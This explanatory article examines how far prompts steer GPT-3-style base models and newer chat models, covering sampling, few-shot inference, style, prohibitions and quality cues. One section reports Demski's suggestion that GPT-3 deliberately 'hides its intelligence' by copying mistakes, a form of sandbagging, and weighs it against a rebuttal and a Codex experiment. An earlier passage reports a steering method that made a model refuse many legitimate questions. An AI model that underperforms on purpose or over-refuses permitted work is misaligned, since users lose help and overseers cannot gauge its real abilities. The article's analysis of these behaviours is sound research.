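# What prompts can and cannot control in GPT-3 style language models

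## What does a prompt do to a model like GPT-3?

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Running it repeatedly produces new text. The prompt is the text a user supplies for the model to continue. In 2020, the prompt was almost the only way users could steer GPT-3. They could not see or change the model's internal numbers, so they wrote the opening of a document and looked at how the model continued it.

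*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its general design. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and its only task was to predict the next token from the text so far. No one taught it to follow requests or rated its answers during training. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

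Outsiders used GPT-3 through an API, a service that let their own software send it text over the internet. OpenAI (2020) opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 and described it as "text in, text out", meaning that it would answer any prompt with a completion intended to match the prompt's pattern. The announcement also advertised fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples and, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. Early users found that they could not yet fine-tune the model, and the option became available to developers in general only in December 2021. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will accept no new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform, even from active customers.

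### From probabilities to text

At each step GPT-3 reads its context, which is everything visible to it at that moment, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The notation for this is p(next token | context), where the bar means "given". A separate procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole completion y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt x is therefore a product:

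p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different text on every run. Each drawn token joins the context, so the model is soon continuing its own output as well as the prompt. GPT-3's context window, the most text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words), shared between the prompt and the completion. By 2026, OpenAI's models accepted prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

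Users could also adjust how the procedure drew its tokens. Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. *Temperature*, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the procedure takes the most likely token every time. *Top-p* sampling instead drops the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the procedure keeps the first two candidates, whose probabilities add up to 90%, and draws between them at odds of two to one.

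A third setting, *best-of*, works on whole completions. The service generates several and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for the interface, still defines the setting this way. A cliché or a repeated phrase can score very well on this measure because the model assigns it a high probability. All these settings reshape a distribution that the prompt has already produced, and none adds information about what the user wants. They are also disappearing. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept custom temperature or top-p values.

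### Worked examples inside the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or a question. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, typically 10 to 100, as many as the context window would hold. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the examples affect its output only as text in the context.

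Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another question set, it rose from 14.4% to 25.3% to 41.5%. The examples answer other questions, so the facts in them can hardly explain why accuracy nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the examples let it adapt.

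The effect is easier to see in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model spreads probability over other valid continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank lines and showed GPT-3 several solved ones, accuracy rose to 86.4%, from 76.2% with no examples in the ordinary format. With only one solved line, it fell to 72.5%. They thought this might be because one line is too little to make the pattern recognisable.

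Enthusiasts soon applied the method beyond benchmarks, to poems, parodies and dialogues. The writer Gwern Branwen called this "prompt programming" because he saw the prompt as a program in ordinary language, which the user rewrites until the model does what they want. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) adopted the name in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* and credited Gwern with the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities to that date. They also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because natural language is far less determinate than code. A prompt makes some continuations more likely than others but doesn't fix what the model does next.

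### The prompt as evidence about a document

How a handful of words can have such effects becomes clearer from the side of training. GPT-3 saw recipes, court rulings, forum quarrels and homework sheets, mostly with nothing to announce which was which. The next token depends heavily on the kind of document, so a model that predicts well has to pick up the kind from the text so far. A prompt then acts as evidence. With d standing for a type of document, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

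p(y | x) = Σ_d p(y | d, x) · p(d | x)

The sum runs over all document types. The first factor is the probability that a document of type d would continue with y after the prompt, and the second is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of that type.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let a bare trivia question come from a quiz page with probability 70% and from a joke page with probability 30%, and ignore all other sources. Quiz pages give the straight answer and joke pages a punchline, so the model answers straight seven times in ten. Now the user lays the question out with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. Half of quiz pages use this layout and 5% of joke pages do. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the layout:

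quiz: 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350
joke: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015
p(quiz | question and layout) = 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.015) ≈ 0.96

Four keystrokes raised the probability of the straight answer from 70% to about 96%, because the layout they create appears on 50% of quiz pages but only 5% of joke pages. If half of all joke pages had also used that layout, the probability would have stayed at 70%, however typical of quizzes the layout looked. If quiz pages gave a wrong answer one time in ten, no layout could raise the probability of a correct answer above 90%, because p(d | x) cannot exceed one and the errors are in the other factor.

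Reynolds and McDonell reached much the same view from practice. They argue that GPT-3's probabilities after a prompt describe how *any* person might have continued it in any plausible setting, rather than how one particular person would. They therefore advise writing prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one. For example, when they gave GPT-3 the line "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence. The prompt doesn't rule this out, since the passage to be translated could be two sentences long. Putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it leaves little room for anything but a translation. On one of the GPT-3 models they tried, this format produced better translations with no examples than OpenAI's own format did with ten.

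Before the user types anything, the model's starting probabilities come from the training text, and OpenAI partly shaped them by choosing how much to draw from each source. Filtered web crawl made up about 82% of the tokens Brown and colleagues collected but only 60% of the training mix, while Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the tokens collected and 3% of the mix. An empty prompt comes close to showing these starting probabilities, because the service then supplies the marker that separated documents in training, and the model writes as if it were starting a new document.

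### Learning from examples as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, formalized this picture as a theorem about few-shot prompts. They call the document type in the formula above a *concept* and write the sum as an integral. In their running example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off at "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the examples only identify the concept, here the kind of short biography in which a nationality follows a name, and the model already has the information about Curie.

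The difficulty is that few-shot prompts look like nothing in the training text. Real biographies go from name to nationality to occupation; they do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump is improbable under every concept and so adds noise to the evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept wins anyway if, for every rival concept, an example carries more information against the rival than the jumps destroy. In symbols, with θ* the right concept, θ a rival, and k the number of tokens in an example:

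Σ_{j=1..k} KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j measures how much the two concepts' predictions for the j-th token differ, and the two ε terms bound the damage at the start of each example and at the separator before it. When the condition holds, the weight of the rival relative to the right concept shrinks like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is a negative number. The arithmetic is the same as in the quiz, where one layout cue cut the odds of the joke reading by a factor of ten, and a second, independent cue of the same strength would cut them by ten again. Longer examples also help, because k grows while the damage per example stays the same.

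A test of this idea used 1,000 synthetic documents, about ten million tokens in all, generated from five artificial concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that steps between unseen states and emits tokens. Small networks trained on these documents learned from examples in the prompt, and did so better with more and longer examples. They failed to do so when all the training documents came from one concept, when the token sequences were random, or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

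*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first interpretation of this kind, and others have since built variants on it. The formula is an identity of probability theory when applied to text, but the claim that GPT-3 computes something close to it is a hypothesis. The theorem does not test this, because it assumes an ideal model that reproduces the training distribution exactly. It also assumes that every document comes from a tidy mixture of simple processes. Even in the miniature world, the theory fit the results only loosely. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, though order should matter little if the model treats them as separate pieces of evidence. Two networks predicted held-out training text equally well, yet the larger learned better from prompts (85% against 81%), and the theory does not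 explain why.

Work on large models has not settled the question. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one study that finds learning from prompts consistent with Bayesian inference and another that finds it is not. The second study tested the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires a Bayesian forecaster's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example drawn from its own forecast. The language models in the study violated it. The document-type formula is therefore best used to predict the direction in which a cue will push a model, and is poor for calculating how far.

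### One good sample and reliable control

In the quiz example, someone who draws five completions from the bare question will get at least one straight answer more than 99% of the time. Anyone who shows others only the best of several samples will therefore almost always have a straight answer to show with either prompt, which hides the difference between 70% and 96%. But a program that asks ten such questions and uses the first completion for each will get ten straight answers about two times in three with the better prompt, and about three times in a hundred with the bare one.

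*Reliable control* here means getting the wanted property in nearly every output, across different inputs and across repeated samples of the same input. A single success shows only that the wanted output is possible. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A poet may be happy to throw away four drafts in five, but a shop would not accept a chatbot that insults one customer in fifty. Rachel Lim, an OpenAI engineer who worked on fine-tuning, made the same distinction when arguing for fine-tuning over prompts alone. She told EnterpriseAI (2021) that there is a huge difference between "a cool demo that you can show on Twitter" and an application with paying users. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports that fine-tuning raised one customer's correct outputs from 83% to 95%, a large gain that still left one output in twenty wrong.

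### Base models and the models most people meet

Nearly everything above concerns base models, which few people now use. If the prompt is only "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may answer, or it may add "What is the capital of Chile?", because lists of questions are a common kind of document. An instruction-trained model will say "Lima". Such a model starts as a base model and is then trained further to follow requests, usually with human ratings of its answers. OpenAI applied this approach to GPT-3 with InstructGPT in 2022.

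An instruction-trained model still produces one token at a time from p(next token | context), and its prompt still conditions everything it writes. But the extra training has largely fixed the document type in advance, so the model treats almost any text as a request to an assistant and replies to it. A user no longer needs "Q:" and "A:" to get an answer. The formula is also less informative, because the probabilities now reflect what raters preferred as well as what documents contain. A 2020 result about prompting GPT-3 may therefore not hold for a current chatbot, and a result about a current chatbot may equally not hold for GPT-3.

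Outsiders can no longer check the old results on the original model. In 2023 OpenAI labelled the text-completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models through it. It shut down davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model on the service, on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci's successor, davinci-002.

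## How far can a prompt set tone and style?

Early users of GPT-3 found that tone was among the easiest things to change. In June 2020, Gwern Branwen typed a heading that announced a new essay by him, and he found GPT-3's imitation of his writing uncanny. The same method worked for imitating the essayists Scott Alexander and Paul Graham. With GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, he would have fine-tuned the model on his essays first.

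Prompts could set genre just as readily. In arr.am's *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), the blogger Arram Sabeti published a hard-boiled detective story by GPT-3 in which a haggard, embittered Harry Potter sits in a dingy office. Sabeti thought the writing was much better than average fan fiction. GPT-3 also produced plenty of non-sequiturs, but he found them easy to weed out. Gwern estimated that, with a good prompt, one sample in three to five was worth showing, compared with one in 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems. This was a huge improvement but still far from reliable control.

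With other prompts, some or all of the output was the wrong kind of text. Scott Alexander had asked whether a program could rewrite Harry Potter in Ernest Hemingway's voice, and Gwern tried the obvious prompt, a plot summary followed by a request to retell it in Hemingway's style. GPT-3 repeated the summary word for word. Reworded requests produced foul-mouthed one-line book reviews, a list of chapter titles, or fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. A heading that introduced poetry by an AI produced poems, then explanations of how neural networks work.

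Gwern eventually wrote the first two or three sentences of a Hemingway parody himself, under a line giving the topic and the byline "By Ernest Hemingway". GPT-3 finished the passage, then wrote parodies of Jane Austen, Arthur Conan Doyle, P. G. Wodehouse and many others, each under its own byline. It failed in a different way under "By George Orwell", where it copied the opening sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without adding a wizard. The more often people quote a writer, the more likely a quotation is to be the best continuation of the byline. Gwern never got GPT-3 to write a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" at any setting, even after he edited new lines into the poem.

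### Naming a style and showing it

The plain request failed where three sentences of parody succeeded because it was evidence for the wrong kind of document. Nabokov never put the words "in the style of Vladimir Nabokov" above his own fiction. Reviewers, teachers setting an exercise, entrants in parody contests and fans on forums write them. To a base model, a prompt that asks for a story in those words is therefore evidence for a document *about* Nabokov's style, and most such documents are by people who write less well than he did. A byline is better evidence because published stories carry bylines, although reviews and collections of quotations also carry the author's name.

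A passage written in the target style is a different kind of evidence from a label, because every word in it counts. Suppose for illustration that a typical word of Gwern's opening is 1.2 times as probable in a parody as in a review. One such word is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply, as in the quiz example, so 60 words favour the parody by 1.2⁶⁰, or more than 50,000 to one. A label of five or six words would have to be extraordinarily distinctive to provide evidence that strong.

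A sample used to show the model a style also conveys its subject. A paragraph by Nabokov about butterflies makes the model more likely to write about butterflies. Older networks trained on a single author had the same problem. They could produce Bram Stoker's sentences, but only about the things Stoker wrote about. Gwern's page of parodies avoided this by keeping Harry Potter constant while the bylines changed, so that the prompt showed which part should vary.

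### Readers rate an instruction-trained GPT-3

These were one man's experiments, and he chose which results to publish. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured success more systematically in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*. They tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, with 288 short prompts and ten outputs for each. Some prompts asked for a style, such as a passage about love that makes the reader angry, and others asked for a structure, such as a sentence of five words. For the styles, crowd workers read a definition and rated how far they agreed that the output fulfilled the prompt, from −2 to 2. The raters often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so small differences between scores mean little.

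Most of the basic styles scored well. An optimistic tone averaged 1.58, a dystopian story 1.57 and a happy mood 1.41. But a humorous tone averaged −0.11 and a comic plot −0.23, so raters on balance disagreed that the text was funny. They hadn't expected comedy to be hard. Across all the style prompts, their estimates of difficulty had almost no relation to the model's scores (a rank correlation of −0.15), so users' sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to which requests will fail.

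When the model failed, it often wrote about the requested style instead of writing in it. When asked for humour, it wrote unfunny text about funny things, and when asked to make the reader angry, it wrote candidly about anger. Lu and colleagues suspect this happens when the model is uncertain how to produce the style. It looks like a milder form of the drift in Gwern's parodies, and it persisted after the extra training.

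The subject also affected the scores. Plain, functional prose scored 1.67 when the topic was writing a paper but 0.27 when it was sunsets, while a request for poetic writing about sunsets scored 1.77. People rarely write functionally about sunsets, and the model had apparently learned style and subject partly together. A tone that works on one topic may therefore fail on another, even with the same instruction. Wording could matter just as much. Flowery prose about writing a paper scored 1.03 with one phrasing and −0.13 with another that meant the same.

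The model was worst at following requests for an exact length. When asked for five words, sentences or paragraphs, it missed 46% of the time. It missed 78% of the time for ten and every time for twenty, though often by a small margin. Adjectives controlled length only loosely, and outputs for "long" overlapped in length with outputs for "short" about a fifth of the time. Emails and computer code had the right layout, but academic papers lacked their usual sections. A style can also depend on counting. GPT-3's imitations of Dr. Seuss disappointed Gwern, who pointed out that *Green Eggs and Ham* uses exactly 50 different words, a rule that can't be inferred from any single passage.

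Lu and colleagues then tried to improve seven of the style prompts by putting a definition of the style, one good example, or an example with an explanation of why it was good before the request. Each change raised the average score, mainly by improving the humorous prompt, but the results stayed far below the maximum. Three other large models, OPT, BLOOM and GLM, did much worse on a small set of the same prompts. They produced degenerate text, such as the prompt repeated over and over, in 53% to 71% of outputs, while text-davinci-002 produced none. Lu and colleagues attributed this to noisier training text and a lack of training on instructions. With such models, writing the opening of the document, as Gwern did, works better than asking for the document.

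### From a general tone to a particular word

Naming a style is now much more likely to work with current instruction-trained models. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at three levels of detail. The broadest level sets an aim, such as enthusiasm. The middle level sets a way of achieving it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the finest sets specific wording, such as "hooray". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the target.

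A prompt can ask for a particular word about as successfully as for a general mood. In the paper's tests, which are scored out of 4, models given an instruction scored between 2.07 and 3.12 on broad features of language and between 1.89 and 3.03 on exact wording. With no steering at all, they scored between 0.00 and 0.14 on exact wording, since few answers contain "hooray" by chance. Neither range with instructions comes close to the full 4 points, however, and checking for one word is about as simple as a test of style can be. The paper's abstract reports that control often weakens as the demands get finer, but this applies mainly to activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs. With one such method, Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 3.12 on broad features to 0.14 on exact wording.

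The same experiment also compared showing a style with naming it. Xu and colleagues ran prompts that included three pairs of answers, each with one answer that matched the target and one that did the opposite. The examples raised the score in 22 of 27 comparisons across three models, three domains and three levels. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, gained most on exact wording in the language domain, from 1.89 to 2.86. Gemma gained in only five of its nine comparisons. For an instruction-trained model, examples are usually worth adding, but leaving them out no longer makes the prompt fail, as it did with the parody.

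### Two qualities at once

People often ask for several qualities at once, such as an email that is persuasive and a little funny. In *From Instruction to Output*, a survey of prompting methods, Zaib and Alhazmi (2026) conclude that prompts work well for one dimension of style, but that adjusting several at once remains a significant challenge because the output tends to favour one at the expense of another.

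In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (January 2026), Labroo, Sheth and colleagues asked three open models to write at five levels of a quality, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, then judged which output in each pair showed more of the quality. The rank correlation between the resulting order and the requested order is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. In a second condition, the prompt also set a level for another quality, and in one version that level varied at random from output to output. The averages below come from 75 story prompts.

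| Quality controlled in stories | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, with persuasiveness varying | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Clarity alone | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Clarity, with politeness varying | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Formality alone | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Formality, with assertiveness varying | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The title overstates the problem for the better models. Qwen3 14B lost only 0.04 on humour, and control over formality barely fell in Gemma or Qwen. Llama lost most of its control over humour. Clarity was the weak point for all three models. When the task was to write an argument, Llama's clarity bore no relation to the requested level even when clarity was the only quality in the prompt (−0.02). One possible reason is that the low end of the scale means writing unclearly, which the models' training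 discourages.

These correlations measure how closely the order of the outputs matches the order of the requested levels. A model whose "maximum humour" is barely funny could still score 1 if its outputs at lower levels were even less funny. The test therefore shows whether a user can turn a quality up and down, but not whether they can get the amount they have in mind.

### Why formal is easier than informal

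*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well nine open models, from 2 to 14 billion parameters, respond to simple requests about style. The paper is mainly about activation steering and uses prompting as a comparison. Each prompt added one clause to a question, such as a request to respond "informally, in a relaxed, conversational way". The questions were the same for every style, ten in each of nine languages. Average scores were 99.2 for formal, 98.2 for serious, 83.9 for humorous and 41.5 for informal.

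A small judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for style and for relevance to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, expressed as a percentage, so a low rating on either pulls it down. These scores are not success rates. If every answer were fully relevant but neutral in register, with a style rating of 1, the formality score would be 67 even though no answer was clearly formal.

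The table also has no scores for the same models without the added clause. Instruction-trained models usually answer factual questions formally and seriously by default, so the scores of 99.2 and 98.2 may mostly reflect that default style. The two lower scores are more informative because those instructions ask for a change. Even so, the judge's scale for register also counts politeness, including the formal and informal words for "you" in languages such as German, so a relaxed but courteous answer can score lower for informality. Two forms of activation steering scored 48.1 and 15.4 on the same measure, which suggests either that it is very hard to make the models less polite or that the judge rarely rates casual answers as casual.

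Individual models differed widely from the average. Informal scores ranged from 16.3 for Llama 3.1 8B to 76.3 for Gemma 2 2B, which is about a quarter of Llama's size. Llama also did much worse than the others on an unambiguous request. When told to respond in English to questions in various languages, it scored 20, while the other eight models scored between 81 and 100. Testing a prompt on one model may therefore reveal very little about how it will work on another.

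### Turning up the strength of a prompt

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines models' tendency to give helpful, articulate, well-mannered answers. It tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. When told to play a student who is weak at mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of a set of school maths problems, against 92.5% when it played a strong student. A model playing a six-year-old could give the melting point of iron to the degree. Other prompts asked for writing at the level of a given age, and the results typically missed the target by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, mostly because the language was too advanced.

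Their remedy is a dial for the strength of the system prompt. At each step the model computes its next-token probabilities twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Where the custom prompt has made a token more likely, the method makes it more likely still. With α for the strength, the new probabilities are proportional to

p_custom(token) × [p_custom(token) / p_default(token)]^α

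and at α = 0 nothing changes. An invented case shows how fast this works. Suppose the model must choose between a grown-up word and a childish one. The default prompt gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a prompt to write like a child gives 60% and 40%. The instruction has quadrupled the chance of the childish word, and yet the grown-up word still wins more often than not. At α = 1 the childish word gets 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and the grown-up word 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4, so the childish word now has a probability of 80%. At α = 2 it has 96%.

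On the maths problems, α = 2 cut the "weak student" score from 91% to 11%. This shows that the original prompt had shifted the model's probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change most answers. Rewording the prompt or raising α can produce a bigger shift, but α = 2 also lowered the "strong student" score, from 92.5% to 75.5%. On a test of checkable instructions, such as length limits and output formats, ordinary prompts scored between 64% and 79% on the stricter measure. All five models improved at α = 1, but at α = 2 four of them scored at least four points lower than at α = 1, and the fifth dropped by almost as much. The method also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which chatbot users cannot access.

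### Telling a model what not to write

A prohibition can backfire with a base model. The sentence "Do not use em dashes" helps only if documents that contain it have fewer em dashes than other documents. Many of the documents that contain it are style guides and arguments about punctuation, which are full of em dashes. The same problem applies to any instruction that names the thing it forbids. This is one reason for Reynolds and McDonell's advice to write prompts that rule out unwanted continuations. For example, several paragraphs without an em dash are good evidence that the next paragraph won't have one either.

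This difficulty persisted after instruction training. ChatGPT became notorious for em dashes, and for a long time users could not get rid of them by asking. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had fixed this for users who put the request in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. He gave no failure rate.

A ban on dashes is harder to follow than a request for a formal tone, partly because a single dash breaks the ban, while a letter with one casual phrase can still be formal. If a page has 40 places where a dash could go and the instruction cuts the chance of one to 2% at each, only about 45% of pages will have no dashes (0.98⁴⁰). For 99% of pages to have none, the chance at each place would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000. An instruction can therefore suppress a habit almost completely while the model still appears to ignore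 it.

Measurements of other prohibitions show the same weakness. In the table by Gurgurov and colleagues, models scored 95.0 when asked to reason step by step and 76.3 when asked to give only the final answer, with no reasoning. Individual models ranged from 56.6 to 97.2 on the second request. Dong and colleagues gave five models a speciality, such as medicine, and told them to refuse questions on anything else. With an ordinary system prompt, the models refused between 18% and 66% of off-topic questions. When the questions were disguised to look relevant, they refused between 1% and 45%, and only Qwen 2.5 14B refused more disguised questions than plain ones.

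A developer can also use the dial to express a prohibition. They replace the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, such as being far too eager to help, and the method pushes the output away from whatever that prompt would make likely. But pushing harder against one kind of answer can also suppress similar answers. With the default prompt as the contrast, α = 1 raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 18% to 61%. The model's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%, and to 44% at α = 2, although Dong and colleagues, who report these results, describe acceptance as stable.

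## Can a prompt raise the quality of the output?

A user who wants a good story in any style can try telling GPT-3 that the story is good. Arram Sabeti tested this in a 2020 blog post, *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. Every prompt began with one of four opening lines and ended with the same invented title and byline, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik. The first opening line, which he expected to work best, called the story "award winning". The second called it only a short story, and the third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". The fourth, which he expected to work worst, said the story came from fanfiction.net, a website where amateurs post stories about other people's characters.

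Sabeti kept the settings constant, with a temperature of 0.75 and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. He published five stories for each opening line without selecting the best. He needed 24 attempts to get those 20 stories because four outputs were something else, such as a story summary or a copyright notice.

Sabeti reported that the results were what he had expected. In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathers around a tall ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one of the fanfiction.net stories, children find long black things moving in the dirt, and their parents call scientists, who explain that these are cockroaches. He also noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction.net set.

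### What twenty stories can show

Publishing every story made this a fairer test than most GPT-3 demonstrations of 2020. But Sabeti was the only judge, he knew which line had produced each story, and he already expected a particular order. With only five samples per line, an opening line that doubled the share of good stories from 30% to 60% would still fail to come out ahead about one time in four.

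The four sets also overlap in quality. One "award winning" story contains a muddled sentence about death, which is certain for everyone but "for some of us it is uncertain in time as well". One of the fanfiction.net stories is a competent opening about a hunter looking for somewhere to cook a can of beans. A reader given the 20 stories in random order would probably assign several to the wrong set.

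The opening lines also differ in more than quality. All five "plz enjoy" stories have a first-person narrator, compared with two of the five under the plain label. This may be chance, but "I wrote this" also cues a personal account. Fanfiction.net suggests young writers and readers, so a simple story about cockroaches may be well matched to its audience rather than badly written.

Sabeti discarded four outputs, one in six, that contained no story, and he does not report which opening lines produced them. That failure rate matters to anyone who wants reliable control. His test is decent evidence that a few words can change the kind of story GPT-3 writes, but weak evidence about how much they change the story's quality.

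### Why a quality label is weak evidence

The document-type formula explains why a label like this should help and also why it should often fail. Suppose that 1% of the stories in the training text are excellent. The phrase "award winning" comes before 20% of the excellent stories and 0.5% of the rest, since publicists and hopeful amateurs use it as well. These figures are invented. Bayes' rule then gives

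excellent: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00200
not excellent: 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495
p(excellent | "award winning") = 0.00200 / 0.00695 ≈ 0.29

The phrase makes an excellent story about 29 times as likely, but seven stories in ten are still not excellent. The best of five samples is excellent 82% of the time with the phrase, compared with 5% without it.

The result depends heavily on how often people use the phrase for ordinary work. If the phrase came before 2% of the other stories instead of 0.5%, the chance of an excellent story would be only about 9%. For the chance to reach 90%, the phrase would have to come before no more than about one in 4,500 of the other stories. Adding more praise provides little new evidence, because a document labeled "award winning" is also likely to be labeled "acclaimed".

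A label also has most of its influence at the start. In seven runs out of ten, the model begins an ordinary story, and each sentence it adds is further evidence that the story is ordinary. After a few hundred words, the two-word label has almost no effect.

Sabeti got a much better story another way. He gave GPT-3 the line "Here's a short story by Terry Pratchett", followed by a title and a first sentence. A script then offered him twelve possible continuations at a time, and the one he chose became part of the context for the next twelve. Towards the end he was rejecting five to ten batches for each choice, or 60 to 120 suggestions, mainly because he wanted the plot to reach a particular ending. The story, in which Death loses his job to a man who renames himself Barry, has some very good jokes. Sabeti added no words of his own after the opening, but much of the story's quality came from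 his choices, which also gave GPT-3 better text to continue.

### Matching the level of the context

A prompt also contains unintended evidence about quality. Gwern warned users to keep typos and errors out of their prompts, because text that begins carelessly usually continues that way, and GPT-3 would predict more careless text. On this view, the "plz" in Sabeti's third opening line affects the quality of the output as much as the rest of the sentence does.

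Players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, often had to "warm up" a session with descriptive passages before the game wrote well. Gwern traced this to Dragon, the game's version of GPT-3, which the developers had fine-tuned on adventure stories. Someone examined those stories in May 2021 and found that much of the writing was terrible. Dragon was therefore strongly biased toward bad prose, and a player had to supply enough good prose to outweigh that bias. Part of the effect has another explanation. AI Dungeon used the much weaker GPT-2 for its first reply to a custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3, so the writing would have improved after the first turn anyway.

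Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described the same behaviour in more worrying terms. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he wrote that GPT-3 was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence", at least in small ways. He said that if a prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 will "intentionally" continue with more of them, and he expected the same, to some extent, with mistakes in reasoning.

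A commenter objected that GPT-3 was doing what its training had rewarded, writing, "It's not a spelling mistake, it's a spelling prediction". If 1% of writers type "shoud" for "should", then a model that predicts text accurately will produce "shoud" 1% of the time too, even after a prompt with no misspellings. The commenter compared this to a person who picks up the way their listener talks and stops saying "ain't" to someone who never says it. It is unclear whether to call that deception, but it doesn't require any intention to hide something.

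Demski agreed that the training objective explained the behaviour, and by the end neither of them thought they disagreed much about what was going on. But he did not accept that the remedy was easy. A developer can run a spellchecker over the training text or penalise misspelt output, but nobody has an equivalent tool for every other kind of mistake a model might copy. The spelling interested him mainly because a model that can spell well or badly to suit the page has some internal record of the difference, and it might have similar records for things that are harder to check.

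The commenter's account explains spelling better, since it predicts the same output with fewer assumptions. Saying the model is "hiding" a better answer also assumes that it has one. That is a safe assumption for spelling, because the same model usually spells well after a well-spelt prompt. Demski was guessing about reasoning, and the way to test the guess was to give one model both good and bad examples and compare its answers.

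### Bugs in the examples

OpenAI tested this on Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning GPT models on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues used 158 small programming tasks. Each task had a description of what the program should do and a set of automatic tests, so they could measure quality without relying on anyone's taste.

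For 30 of the tasks, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these programs should list the planets between any two that the user names, but it returns nothing for Earth and Mercury because it only works when the user names the inner planet first. Each prompt showed Codex three tasks with solutions, either all correct or all subtly wrong, and then described a different task, so Codex could not fail simply by copying a wrong answer.

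Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. Adding a comment that told the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Such comments hardly ever appear in real code, so for a model trained to continue code, the comment is much weaker evidence about what comes next than three faulty programs are.

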